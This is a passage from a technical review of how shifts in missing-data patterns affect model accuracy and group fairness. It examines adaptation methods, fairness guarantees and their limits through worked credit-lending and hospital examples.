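| Log of form versions, data suppliers and failed matches | The deployer mistakes a recording change for a change in people | No |
| Old model run on past cases with each group's new gaps | A known change in missingness will widen the true positive rate gap | No, but needs past ones |
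| Random approval of some applicants | Creditworthy people whom the lender refuses do not appear in its repayment data | Yes |
| Number of people and margin of error for each group, with a count of those whose group is unknown | A group seems to be treated fairly because the data are too few | Only for error rates |
| Each group's true and false positive rates, as well as the gaps | A gap closes because the model gets worse for everyone | Yes |

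## Can a model be adapted to a new missingness pattern or trained to withstand one?

A deployer that finds a missingness shift can collect new outcomes and retrain its model, but a lender may wait years for those outcomes. Some methods avoid the wait by adjusting the model with target rows whose outcomes are still unknown. Others train a model in advance to handle unseen missingness patterns. Both aim to keep predictions accurate on average, which does not ensure fairness. In the credit bureau example, the true positive rate gap was still 20 points after the switch, even though the lender's predictions were the best possible.

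### Measuring a change in hidden gaps

If a table records missing values as zeros, the data can't show how many values are missing. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, half of the true values in a column are 1 and half of those go missing, so a quarter of the recorded values are 1. The same table results if a quarter of the true values are 1 and none go missing, so the missing rate could be 50% or zero.

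To adapt a model, however, a developer needs to know only how the rate has changed. Let q be the true share of non-zero values in a column, which is the same in source and target, and let m_s and m_t be the missing rates. The recorded shares of non-zero values are (1 − m_s)q and (1 − m_t)q. Dividing one by the other removes q:

1 − r = (1 − m_t) / (1 − m_s) = non-zero share in target / non-zero share in source

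Zhou and colleagues call r the relative missing rate. If 60% of a column's values are non-zero in the source and 45% are in the target, then 1 − r is 45/60, or 0.75, so the target lacks a quarter of the values that the source would have recorded. This is true whether the source recorded every value or had already lost some.

One adaptation algorithm hides a random share r of each column's non-zero values in the source data. The share r is set so that a true value survives with probability (1 − m_s)(1 − r) = 1 − m_t, where m_s and m_t are the column's missingness rates in the source and target data. The developer can then train any type of model on rows with known outcomes and the target's missingness rates.

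This works only if no column has become more complete. In the vaccination example, a new question on the intake form would increase the number of recorded vaccinations and make r negative. The provider cannot fill the gaps in its training data, because it does not know which zeros belong to vaccinated patients. The algorithm leaves such columns as they are, so the altered source data no longer match the target.

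### A correction for linear models

For linear models, Zhou and colleagues found a correction that works whether the missing rates rise or fall. The coefficients that minimise squared error in the target are

β_t = E_t[X̃ᵀX̃]⁻¹ E_t[X̃ᵀY]

where X̃ is the recorded row, with zeros in its gaps. The first factor describes how the columns vary together, and a developer can estimate it from target rows without outcomes. The second factor describes how each column varies with the outcome, so it seems to require target outcomes. But if values go missing completely at random, each entry is the complete-data value multiplied by the share of values that survive:

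E[X̃_j Y] = (1 − m_j) E[X_j Y]

The developer can therefore calculate the target's entry from the source's:

E_t[X̃_j Y] = (1 − m_t,j) / (1 − m_s,j) × E_s[X̃_j Y] = (1 − r_j) E_s[X̃_j Y]

In the preprint, Proposition 2 and the algorithm based on it misprint the factor 1 − r as r, although the preceding line of the proof contains the correct ratio. If the missing rates had not changed, r would be zero, and the printed formula would set every coefficient to zero.

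In the earlier example with b = 3, c = 1 and a = −3, where X₁ was complete in the source and always missing in the target, the correction gives the best possible coefficient for X₂. The average product of X₂ and Y in the source is 1, which needs no adjustment because X₂ is never missing. The average square of X₂ is 10, so the corrected coefficient is 1/10. The squared error falls from 10 to 1.9 without the developer seeing any target outcomes.

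### Gains in simulations

Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on two small simulations and on three public datasets, whose real outcomes they replaced with linear functions of the columns. The next table covers cases where some missing rates rose and others fell. It gives the squared error on the target data divided by the variance of the outcome, so a model that always predicts the mean would score 1.

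| Data | Model | Unadjusted | Extra gaps | Linear correction | Trained on target outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with two identical columns | Linear | 1.259 | 0.473 | 0.186 | 0.178 |
| | XGBoost | 0.166 | 0.425 | – | 0.166 |
| Simulation with opposing effects | Linear | 1.103 | 0.492 | 0.209 | 0.206 |
| | XGBoost | 0.475 | 0.473 | – | 0.200 |
| Bank marketing | Linear | 0.480 | 0.459 | 0.442 | 0.433 |
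| | XGBoost | 0.500 | 0.503 | – | 0.453 |
| Thyroid | Linear | 0.320 | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0.251 |
| | XGBoost | 0.352 | 0.381 | – | 0.274 |

The linear correction almost matched a model trained on target outcomes in both simulations, but the gains were much smaller with columns from real datasets. Adding gaps made XGBoost worse in several cases, most of all in the simulation with two identical columns. There, the unadjusted model had already learned that a 1 in either column reveals the true value, so it needed no adaptation, and the added gaps deleted information the model could have used. Adding gaps helped more when no column's missing rate fell. On the bank data, it reduced XGBoost's error from 0.305 to 0.287, the same error as training on target outcomes.

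The simulated gains also depend on the outcome having almost no noise. The paper's equations give the noise a variance of 1, but no model could then achieve an error below 0.8 in the simulation with identical columns. The reported errors are consistent with noise close to zero. With a variance of 1, the correction would reduce the error from about 1.05 to 0.84.

### Failure on two real hospitals

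Zhou and colleagues ran a harder test on the eICU records. They trained a linear model on data from one hospital to predict which patients would die within 48 hours, then applied it at another. The hospitals had 3,006 and 2,663 patients, and about 10% died at each. The table gives the AUC.

| Trained at → applied at | Unadjusted | Extra gaps | Linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 → hospital 1 | 0.593 | 0.555 | 0.540 |
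| Hospital 1 → hospital 2 | 0.576 | 0.511 | 0.556 |

The unadjusted model ranked patients best in both directions, though its confidence intervals overlapped the linear correction's. The correction's squared error was clearly worse than the unadjusted model's, at 0.439 compared with 0.143 at hospital 1 and 0.373 compared with 0.122 at hospital 2.

The method failed because it treats every difference in the share of non-zero values as a difference in missingness. One column recorded whether a patient's average systolic blood pressure was below about 100. It was 1 for 33% of patients at hospital 1 and 13% at hospital 2. Hospital 2 may have had a smaller share of patients with low blood pressure, but the method assumes that it failed to record some cases.

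The same error can affect group membership. African American patients made up 14.1% of patients at hospital 1 and 7.1% at hospital 2. When adapting a model from hospital 1 to hospital 2, the algorithm that adds missing values would erase the race marker for about half of hospital 1's African American patients. Zhou and colleagues did not measure either method's effect on group fairness.

Even in a stable population, a single missing rate for everyone can hide changes that differ by group. Suppose the lender in the credit bureau example stores missing credit records as zeros. The share of applicants with a recorded 1 rises from 45% to 50% in group A and falls from 45% to 40% in group B. If the groups are the same size, the overall share stays at 45%, so the estimated r is zero and the model does not change.

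The lender could estimate r separately for each group, since the derivation holds within any group whose values go missing at random. It would find that group B has lost one in nine of its records. However, these estimates need a lot of data. If 10% of a column's values are non-zero and the rate has not changed, 3,000 rows each from source and target give an estimate of r with a 95% margin of about ±0.15. With 200 rows each, as a small group might have, the margin is about ±0.6.

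### Reweighting when gaps are marked

If the table marks its gaps and the shift is ignorable, the outcome has the same distribution given the recorded row in source and target. A developer can then train on the source data with each row weighted by

w = P_t(x_obs, m) / P_s(x_obs, m)

For any model, the weighted average error in the source equals the average error in the target. The developer can train a classifier to tell source rows from target rows and derive the weights from its predicted odds.

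In an earlier example, X₁ went missing at random for 20% of source rows and 60% of target rows. Source rows missing X₁ get a weight of 0.6/0.2, or 3, and the others get 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A linear model trained on the weighted rows has an error of 1.84 in the target, the lowest possible for a linear model, compared with 2.10 without weights. However, the weighted fit is less precise because it relies heavily on a fifth of the rows, so 1,000 weighted rows give only about as much precision as 500 unweighted ones.

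Reweighting cannot help with missingness patterns that never occur in the source data, but if the source is more complete than the target, the developer can create those patterns by deleting values.

Reweighting does not improve the predictions or fairness of a model flexible enough to have learned the best prediction for every missingness pattern, however much data it has. Adaptation can also create a fairness gap, as it did for the lender that excluded group membership and refitted its model after the switch.

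### When missingness depends on hidden values

Reweighting fails if a shift changes how a missing value relates to the outcome. In the job example, all the source rows with a missing value look the same, so they get the same weight, and the model still predicts a 50% chance of repayment when only 20% of the target applicants with a missing value repay.

Stokes and colleagues propose treating this as an imputation problem. Because the source and target may have different missingness mechanisms, the developer imputes each separately, using a method designed for MNAR data. The developer then trains a model on the completed source rows and their missingness indicators, and applies it to the completed target rows. If the population has also changed, the developer calculates weights from the completed rows and uses them in training.

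Their Theorem 1 gives the avoidable error of this procedure in large samples as

P(missing) × average squared difference between the best prediction and the model's prediction from the filled row

where the average covers only target rows with gaps. It assumes that the outcome depends on the complete row and its missingness pattern in the same way in both source and target, and that the model learns this relationship correctly. If the relationship is also continuous, so that a small change in an input causes only a small change in the prediction, the error shrinks as the filled values approach the true ones.

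That last condition is demanding, because an imputer can recover every hidden value only if the visible values and the missingness pattern together determine it. This is true in the job example, where a blank always means no steady job. In the earlier income example, the blanks hid incomes of both $20,000 and $50,000. No imputer could tell these apart, so it could at best fill in the average hidden income, $26,000. That would be enough if repayment rose in a straight line with income, but not if it jumped at some threshold.

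Even the correct average is difficult to find. Stokes and colleagues note that if missingness depends on the hidden value itself (missing not at random, or MNAR), the data cannot identify the complete distribution without assumptions about its mathematical form. All their simulations used MNAR data. They compared Bayesian models, chained equations and variational autoencoders (neural networks), and concluded that their procedure can handle missingness shift and covariate shift together if the imputer can recover the MNAR structure in both source and target. But the Bayesian models needed the outcome to impute without bias, and the outcome is unknown in the target.

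Adaptation is easier when missingness has no direct connection to the outcome once the complete row is known. The developer can then learn the outcome's relationship to the columns using only source rows with no missing values. Only the target data needs imputation, unless the population has changed too.

The theorem limits only the average error over the whole target, so the error for a small group could be much higher. If a group makes up 5% of the target, its average squared error could be 20 times the overall average.

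### What a stable population can reveal

Target rows without outcomes can sometimes show how missingness depends on hidden values. Suppose the source has no gaps, and half of the applicants have a steady job. In the target, 50% of applicants report a steady job, 30% report none and 20% leave the field blank. If the population is the same, all the applicants with steady jobs answered, so everyone who left the field blank has no steady job. The lender can delete the job field for a random 40% of source applicants without a steady job and retrain the model. It will then correctly predict a 20% repayment rate for applicants who left the field blank.

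A change in the population could produce the same target figures. If 62.5% of the new applicants had steady jobs and a random 20% of all applicants left the field blank, the lender would again see 50% with a job, 30% without one and 20% blank. Then 57.5% of the applicants with a blank would repay, and the retrained model would underestimate their chance of repaying by 37.5 percentage points. The lender needs other evidence that the population is stable, such as employment figures from another source.

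Ouyang and Key (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Generalization in the Presence of Distribution and Missingness Shift*, had already automated this kind of deletion with a masker, a neural network that selects which training values to hide. The masker is trained to make the masked training rows resemble the test rows, in both their values and their missingness indicators, by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two samples differ. It uses test rows without their outcomes, so it adapts a model to a particular target distribution and does not prepare it for an unknown one. Ouyang and Key expected the masker to help most when the training data had few missing values and the test data had many.

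On a fraud detection dataset, the masker raised average AUC over ten runs from 86.29% to 87.25%. In a simulation, the first of two columns was missing from test rows whenever its value was between −3.5 and 0, and its other values were also shifted. The masker reduced mean squared error from 17.7 to 2.6, and a version that also made the model's internal representations of training and test rows more alike reduced it to 0.3.

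These figures average over all test rows. The discrepancy measure also depends mainly on large groups, because a mismatch that affects 1% of rows barely changes it. A masker could therefore match the overall pattern of missing values well and still misrepresent the pattern in a small group.

### Training for gaps nobody has seen

Without target data, a developer can try to prepare a model for many possible missingness patterns. NeuMISE, described earlier, does this through its network design. *MIRRAMS* (Lee, Kang and Kim, 2025) instead changes the training process by hiding extra values at random and training the model on each row both with and without the extra gaps.

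The method is based on mutual information. The model's output should contain as much information about the outcome as the row it came from, whether or not the row has extra gaps. The outputs for a row with and without the extra gaps should share only the information that predicts the outcome, so that they do not reflect which values were missing.

Nobody can calculate these quantities directly, so Lee and colleagues use three losses, combined as

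L = L₁ + λ₁L₂ + λ₂L₃

L₁ penalises wrong predictions on the original rows, and L₂ penalises them on the rows with extra gaps. When the model is at least 95% confident in the class it predicts for an original row, L₃ penalises it if its prediction for the row with extra gaps differs from that class. Lee and colleagues set both weights to 15 and the extra masking ratio to 0.2 in their main experiments.

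They tested the method on ten datasets, with 0%, 15% or 30% of values missing in training and test data. The next table gives some of the average AUCs, in percent, for MAR data. CatBoost, like XGBoost, builds trees in sequence. SAINT is a neural network with an architecture similar to that of MIRRAMS.

| Missing in training → test | MIRRAMS | SAINT | CatBoost | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% → 0% | 91.9 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
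| 0% → 30% | 87.6 | 82.4 | 84.0 | 75.3 |
| 15% → 0% | 90.1 | 89.2 | 88.9 | 90.3 |
| 15% → 30% | 87.5 | 85.9 | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| 30% → 15% | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.0 | 88.1 |

MIRRAMS had the largest advantage when the training data were complete and the test data were not. Results for MNAR data were similar: MIRRAMS scored 87.9 and CatBoost 83.0 when the missing rate rose from zero in training to 30% in testing. XGBoost did slightly better than MIRRAMS when 15% of the training values and none of the test values were missing, although Lee and colleagues say their method consistently outperformed the others.

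Much of the advantage may come from training on rows with gaps. On test data with 30% missing, XGBoost scored 75.3 after training on complete data and 86.3 after training on data with 15% missing. Any developer can delete training values, and the comparison does not show how the other methods would have performed with the same extra gaps. It also omits pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN. On complete data, removing the L₂ loss reduced MIRRAMS's score from 91.9 to 90.8, and removing L₃ reduced it to 91.4, so both losses contributed something.

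Lee and colleagues emphasise that MIRRAMS does not assume MCAR, MAR or MNAR data. A developer can therefore use it on any table, but it can still fail after some shifts, because training with extra random gaps does not reveal what a blank will predict once its cause changes. If the lender in the job example trained it on complete data, the model would learn from the random gaps that half of the applicants with a blank repay. That estimate would be wrong by 30 points if only applicants without a steady job left the field blank in the target data.

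Extra gaps can also weaken a useful signal. Suppose that in the source data, 40% of applicants without a steady job leave the field blank and nobody else does, so only 20% of applicants with a blank repay. Hiding another fifth of the visible answers adds people with steady jobs to the blanks. With the published weights, the model's best prediction of the repayment rate for applicants with a blank rises to 36%. That is 16 points too high if nothing shifts. It is closer to the truth than 20% if gaps later become completely random and half of the applicants with a blank repay.

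The confidence rule in L₃ can also distort predictions. In another invented example, applicants fall into two equal halves with repayment rates of 97% and 30%, and a single column shows which half an applicant belongs to. When that column is hidden, the correct prediction is 63.5%. L₃ counts only the first half, because the model is not confident enough about the second, and this raises the prediction to about 76%. A lender with a 70% cutoff would then approve everyone with a gap in that column, and so approve more people from a group with more gaps. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, so it could miss this error. Lee and colleagues report the AUC for whole datasets, not error rates by group.

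### Should a model use missingness as a signal?

Researchers disagree about whether a model should learn from what is missing if the missingness mechanism may change. Catoire and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the two aims described earlier, which they call missingness-conditional prediction, P(Y | x_obs, m), and missingness-unconditional prediction, P(Y | x_obs).

One reason to use the pattern is that extra information cannot make the best possible prediction worse and often makes it better. Another is that a developer can learn the conditional prediction under any missingness mechanism, because the data contain the visible values, the pattern and the outcome together. The developer can, for example, fit a separate model for each pattern, or fill gaps with a constant and train a flexible model.

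The unconditional prediction is safer under a missingness shift if it is correct, but it is harder to get right. Multiple imputation without indicators can produce the correct prediction if missingness depends only on visible values and the outcome, and if the models have the right form. In Catoire and colleagues' simulations, multiple imputation reached neither of the two best predictions when missingness also depended on hidden values. A developer who leaves out the indicators to protect against a shift may therefore lose accuracy without gaining stability.

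Catoire and colleagues applied both approaches to data from 678 patients admitted to a hospital in Bordeaux after high-energy accidents between 2017 and 2019. The task was to predict severe injury from age, altered mental status, a clotting disorder and low blood oxygen. Of the 678 patients, 147 (21.7%) had a severe injury. Age was always recorded, but 37.5% of patients lacked at least one of the other values. An unconscious patient cannot report a clotting disorder, for example, and staff may not measure oxygen in someone who looks stable.

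The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Method | Uses the missingness pattern? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each pattern | Yes | 0.165 |
| Multiple imputation | No | 0.228 |
| Multiple imputation with indicators | Yes | 0.299 |

The separate models did best overall, mainly because they scored 0.129 on the 424 patients with complete data, compared with 0.229 for multiple imputation (lower is better). They did worse than multiple imputation on most of the rarer patterns. For example, they scored 0.343 on the 15 patients missing both the oxygen and the clotting information, compared with 0.236 for multiple imputation.

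These results are weak evidence for either side. Predicting a 21.7% risk for everyone would score about 0.170, and both versions of multiple imputation did worse. Catoire and colleagues suggest that the version with indicators needed interaction terms, which would let a column's effect depend on which other values are missing. But even without them, a logistic regression can give everyone the same prediction, and one with so few coefficients should not overfit 677 patients this badly. The poor scores may come from some other problem with fitting or calibration.

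The published counts show how informative missingness was. Of the 121 patients with no oxygen result, 48 (40%) had severe injuries, compared with 18% of the others. A model that used only whether the result was missing would have a Brier score of 0.163, which is 0.007 better than predicting the overall rate of 21.7% for everyone. If the hospital changed its procedure so that the same share of results was missing completely at random, the model would still predict 40% for patients without a result, and its score would rise to 0.177, which is 0.007 worse than the constant prediction.

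In this simple case, the gain from using missingness equals the loss after the signal disappears, so missingness is worth using if the signal is more likely to last than to disappear. The loss would be larger if the signal reversed, for instance if staff began skipping the test mainly for patients with minor injuries. Catoire and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms and recommend that developers choose and state their aim before building a model. They did not test the effect of a missingness shift.

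Choosing between the two predictions does not settle whether a model is fair. In the credit bureau example, both are 50% for an applicant without a record, so the true positive rate gap grows to 20 points with either. In other cases, the choice could shift errors from one group to another. Suppose a hospital gives priority to patients with a predicted risk above 30%, and a missing oxygen result indicates a 40% risk. A model that uses missingness gives patients without a result priority, while one that ignores it may not. If staff then start to skip the test for one group regardless of injury severity, the model that uses missingness will give priority to many of that group's patients with minor injuries. If places are limited, severely injured patients from other groups could lose theirs. Catoire and colleagues compare scores by missingness pattern, but not by sex, age or any other group.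 The fairness interventions for missing values described earlier also let the model use missingness, so they carry the same risk if its meaning changes.

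## Can a fairness guarantee be made to hold when missingness shifts?

A fairness guarantee holds under a shift only if its proof allows for that kind of shift. Most published guarantees cover changes in the makeup of the population or in how common an outcome is. A developer can extend some of them to missingness shift, but only under assumptions that can easily fail when a form or data supplier changes.

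### From complete rows to complete data

A developer who deletes incomplete rows measures fairness only among people with complete records. Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, asked how far this measurement can be from the gap in the whole population if nobody's values were missing. Their gap is the difference between two groups' average prediction errors. They estimate it from the complete rows, giving more weight to kinds of rows that are seldom complete. With high probability,

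|true gap − measured gap| ≤ (d₀ + s₀) + (d₁ + s₁)

For each group, d is the total variation distance between the weighted complete rows and the whole group, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The sampling term s shrinks as the number of complete rows grows. The right weights make d zero, so the measured gap converges to the true one. If the weights are wrong, collecting more data does not remove d. For example, if d is 0.05 in each group, the upper bound on the error stays at or above 10 percentage points.

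In a simulation with 50,000 people per group, completeness depended only on group membership, so equal weights were correct. The 95% interval for the gap ran from 0 to 25 points, and the true gap was about 13. The interval excludes gaps above 25 points, but it includes 0, so it doesn't show whether a gap exists.

Zhang and Long also deleted values from COMPAS and compared several weightings. The table gives the average error in the measured gap between men and women, in percentage points.

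| Weights | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| From the true probabilities of being complete | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Estimated by logistic regression | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Estimated by a support vector machine | 1.4 | 46.5 | 9.6 |

Using inaccurate weights can be far worse than using none. In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities, and under MNAR a developer cannot estimate them without further assumptions. In related work, Goel and colleagues proved that if entire rows are missing systematically, group error rates calculated naively from the remaining rows stay wrong even with unlimited data.

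The bound covers one missingness shift, from a source with missing values to a target with none. It would suit a lender that makes every question compulsory and gets truthful answers. It does not cover a target with missing values or a model that relies on imputation. In the credit bureau example, the model makes no mistakes on complete rows, so the groups' error rates would not differ if everyone had a record. After the switch, however, 20% of group B lack one, and the groups' error rates differ by 10 points.

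### When outcomes or group sizes change

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves that equalized odds still holds when the outcome becomes more or less common within each group, as long as people with the same outcome and group have the same distribution of inputs before and after. The credit bureau switch breaks this assumption. Among future repayers in group B, 90% had a visible record before the switch and 80% had one afterwards, and the group's true positive rate falls by the same amount. Singh and colleagues' method would leave the credit record out of the model.

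The same paper proposes estimating a model's error rates in the target without outcome data from there, by carrying over each group's true and false positive rates from the source. After the switch, this method would estimate a true positive rate of 90% for both groups and a gap of zero, but the real rates are 100% and 80%.

Its method for demographic parity is more useful here. It adjusts each group's cutoff until the selection rates match in the new rows. A deployer can count selections whatever caused the shift, so this step doesn't depend on the assumption about inputs. In a synthetic test, the full method reduced the selection rate gap from 10.6 to 2.0 points, and adjusting the cutoffs without correcting for the change in outcomes reduced it to 2.3. But restoring demographic parity can break equalized odds, and the equalized odds gap rose from about 3 points to about 15.

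Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, propose a definition of fairness broad enough to include missingness shift. A model is ε-stable if no change within a stated class moves the distribution of its predictions by more than ε. Their results on group fairness, however, use a much narrower class, in which only the groups' shares of the population change. If π is group 1's share, and r₀ and r₁ are the two selection rates, then

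overall selection rate = r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀)

If the selection rates are 80% and 40%, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as π rises from 0 to 1. The largest possible change equals the gap between the two rates, so a model with no gap is perfectly stable. A similar result links stability to the gap in true positive rates.

Both results assume that the rates within each group stay fixed, but a missingness shift can change them. Before the credit bureau switch, both groups have a true positive rate of 90%, so the overall rate is 90% for any mix of the two. The model is perfectly stable under changes in the mix, yet the switch opens a 20-point gap between the groups' true positive rates.

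### Any shift up to a stated size

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) starts with a limit on how far each group's distribution may move. Its guarantee is defined as the largest disparity that any target distribution within those limits could produce. This covers missingness shift if the inputs are the recorded values and the missingness indicators. Calculating the guarantee's value requires further assumptions.

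Chen and colleagues calculate limits for two cases. One is label shift, which keeps the distribution of inputs given outcome and group fixed and so excludes the credit bureau switch. The other is covariate shift within each group. That includes a missingness shift if the table marks its gaps and the shift is ignorable within each group. For two groups, the limit on the selection rate gap is then

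gap in target ≤ gap in source + Σ √(β_g(1 − β_g) V_g)

Here β_g is group g's selection rate in the source, and V_g is the variance of the weights that would make the group's source rows match its target rows.

In the credit bureau example, the source gap is zero, and β is 0.45 and V is 1/9 in both groups. The limit is 2 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 9), or 33 points, while the actual gap after the switch is 10 points. The limit is loose because the formula uses only the size of the change in each group, not which rows became more common. If a missingness pattern occurs in the target but never in the source, the formula gives no limit.

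The corresponding theorem for the true positive rate gap needs lower and upper limits on each group's rate, so most of the work of bounding the gap remains. Chen and colleagues also tried their formulas on about 1.6 million American census records. When they applied income models trained in one state to other states, the limit on the selection rate gap was useful only for some cutoffs.

### A certificate for the altered data

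*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) tested a fairness certificate on data with missing values. The method uses a decision tree to sort people into a limited number of cells. Any model trained later receives only each person's cell as input, so it can treat the groups differently only to the extent that the cells reveal group membership. If b is the best achievable accuracy at guessing the group from the cell, averaged over the two groups, then no model's selection rate gap can exceed 2b − 1. The certificate is an upper limit on 2b − 1, at 95% confidence.

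Without a shift, the certificate held in tests on a health dataset. One model had a fairness gap of 26.2 points, below its certified limit of 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more models on the same cells, including 12 trained to be as unfair as possible, and every gap stayed below that limit.

For the test with missing values, they split a national census dataset in two and built the cells from one part. In the other part, they removed 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the values at random and filled the gaps with the most common value or the mean. They trained models on the altered part and calculated a certificate from it. They plot the results and describe them only as "some degradation".

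The experiment does not show whether a certificate holds when missingness shifts, because each certificate came from data that already had the new missing values. It was also a mild test, since men and women were equally likely to lose values.

A certificate issued before a shift can fail afterwards. Suppose the credit bureau lender uses three cells, for a good record, a bad record and no record. Before the switch, both groups are spread over the cells in the same way, so with enough data the certificate is close to zero. After the switch, 20% of group B and nobody in group A has no record. A model that refuses only people with no record then has a selection rate gap of 20 percentage points.

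The lender could issue a new certificate for selection rates without waiting for repayments, though, because the calculation needs only each person's cell and group. The version for true positive rates requires repayment outcomes.

### A limit based on missing rates

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, come closest to what a deployer facing a missingness shift needs. They assume that the frequencies of one variable T change and that everything else, given T, stays the same:

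P_s(X, Y, S | T = t) = P_t(X, Y, S | T = t)

S is the attribute whose groups the developer wants to protect, and T is the attribute whose frequencies may shift. The developer states a range for the frequency of each value of T. An algorithm called Shifty then trains a model on part of the data and uses the rest to calculate an upper confidence limit on the model's unfairness under the worst frequencies in those ranges. It returns the model if this limit meets the developer's requirement and otherwise returns nothing. In experiments on the Adult dataset, the requirement concerned race and the shift was in the proportions of men and women. Models from earlier methods sometimes violated the requirement after the shift, while Shifty's did not.

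Giguere and colleagues intended T for demographic variables, but it could be the combination of group and missingness pattern. The pattern alone would not be enough, because the people who share a pattern can change. In the credit bureau example, group B makes up half of the people without a record before the switch and all of them afterwards, while the makeup of each combination of group and pattern stays the same. Every combination must also occur in the training data, because the method reweights existing rows.

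A developer can also calculate the worst case directly, because a group's true positive rate is an average over missingness patterns. If each group's approval rate among future repayers with a given pattern stays fixed, the gap between two groups' true positive rates is linear in the pattern frequencies, so it is largest at the edge of the permitted ranges. Linear programming can find this maximum even when there are many patterns.

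In the credit bureau example, each group's true positive rate is 100% minus its missing rate, so the gap is the difference between the two missing rates. If both missing rates stay between 5% and 15%, the gap cannot exceed 10 percentage points.

The calculation also works for a less tidy model. Suppose the lender approves 90% of group A's future repayers with a record and 50% of those without, compared with 85% and 30% in group B. When 10% of each group lack a record, the gap is 6.5 points. The largest gap within the same ranges is about 11 points, when 5% of group A and 15% of group B lack a record.

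The ranges have to cover combinations of columns. In an earlier example, the lender could judge applicants by either their income or their bank balance, and refused only those who lacked both. If each column's missing rate stays between 5% and 15%, the share of a group that lacks both can be anything from zero to 15%, so two groups' refusal rates can differ by as much as 15 points.

The developer must also estimate the approval rate for each pattern, often from few people. With 20 future repayers in a pattern, the 95% margin of error on an approval rate near 50% is about 22 points. If at most 15% of future repayers have that pattern, this adds only about 3 points to the uncertainty in the group's true positive rate. Imprecise estimates for a rare pattern therefore weaken the guarantee only slightly, as long as the pattern remains rare.

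### When different people fall into the same pattern

Approval rates within a missingness pattern can change even if the shift is ignorable. Suppose the lender approves every future repayer whose income is known. If income is missing, it approves only those over 40, who make up half of the future repayers in each group. At first, income is missing for a random 10% of each group, and both true positive rates are 95%. Later, income is missing only for people over 40 in group A and only for younger people in group B, but it is still missing for 10% of each group's future repayers. The true positive rates become 100% and 90%, whereas a calculation that held the approval rates within each pattern fixed would have predicted no gap.

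Age is always recorded, so the lender can repair the calculation by treating "no income, over 40" and "no income, 40 or under" as separate patterns. Approval rates within these patterns are constant again, so the worst case over their frequencies is correct. The same approach works whenever the patterns are fine enough to capture everything that missingness depends on. But splitting on ten yes-or-no columns that are never missing would turn each pattern into 1,024, most of which would contain too few people to measure an approval rate.

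If missingness depends on hidden values or on the outcome, the lender cannot split the patterns in this way, because it doesn't know which people belong in each part. A group's overall missing rate then no longer gives the missing rate among its future repayers, which the true positive rate depends on.

### How loose is a guarantee over every mechanism?

A fairness guarantee that covers every possible missingness mechanism may be too weak to be useful. If the lender sets no limits on missingness, all of group A's future repayers could have records and none of group B's, and the gap could reach 100 percentage points. Limits on the missing rates help but may not be enough.

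The next table gives the largest possible true positive rate gap for the original lender, which refuses everyone without a record. Half of each group would repay, and the visible records are correct.

| Who lacks a record within each group | Both missing rates 10% | Both between 5% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 0 points | 10 points |
| Future repayers and defaulters, neither more than twice as likely as the other | 7 points | 17 points |
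| Anyone | 20 points | 30 points |

In the last row, with a 15% missing rate in group B, everyone in that group without a record could be a future repayer. Future repayers make up half of the group, so 30% of them would lack a record. In group A, all the missing records could belong to future defaulters, which would leave that group's true positive rate at 100%.

The middle row is a compromise, and its factor of two has to come from knowledge of how the records go missing, because it cannot be estimated from the training data. In simulations for *Analysis of Missingness Scenarios for Observational Health Data*, a method that made the wrong assumption about missingness misjudged a model's accuracy in deployment by up to 25 points, and the error could not have been detected during training. A lender unsure of the factor can report the limit for several values.

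*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) also reports a range when group membership is missing from the data used to test a model. It combines separate datasets that share some columns and calculates fairness for the joint distributions consistent with them. In its experiments, which used few variables, the ranges always contained the true value.

The lender can also lower the limit by relying less on the record. Suppose it checks the bank history of everyone who lacks a record, and the check identifies 80% of future repayers in both groups. If the check works equally well for those who lack a record, the limit falls from 30 points to 6. If any missingness mechanism is possible, the limit falls only to 20 points, because the 20% of group B's future repayers whom the check would miss could all lack a record.

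The lender can reasonably promise only that the gap will stay within 17 points if each group's missing rate stays between 5% and 15%, the factor of two holds, the same share of each group would repay, and nobody changes the model or the way it handles missing values. The lender can check the missing rates every month, but it needs repayment outcomes, including some from applicants approved at random, to check the factor of two. The credit bureau switch moves both groups' missing rates outside the range, so the lender would know at once that its promise no longer applied.
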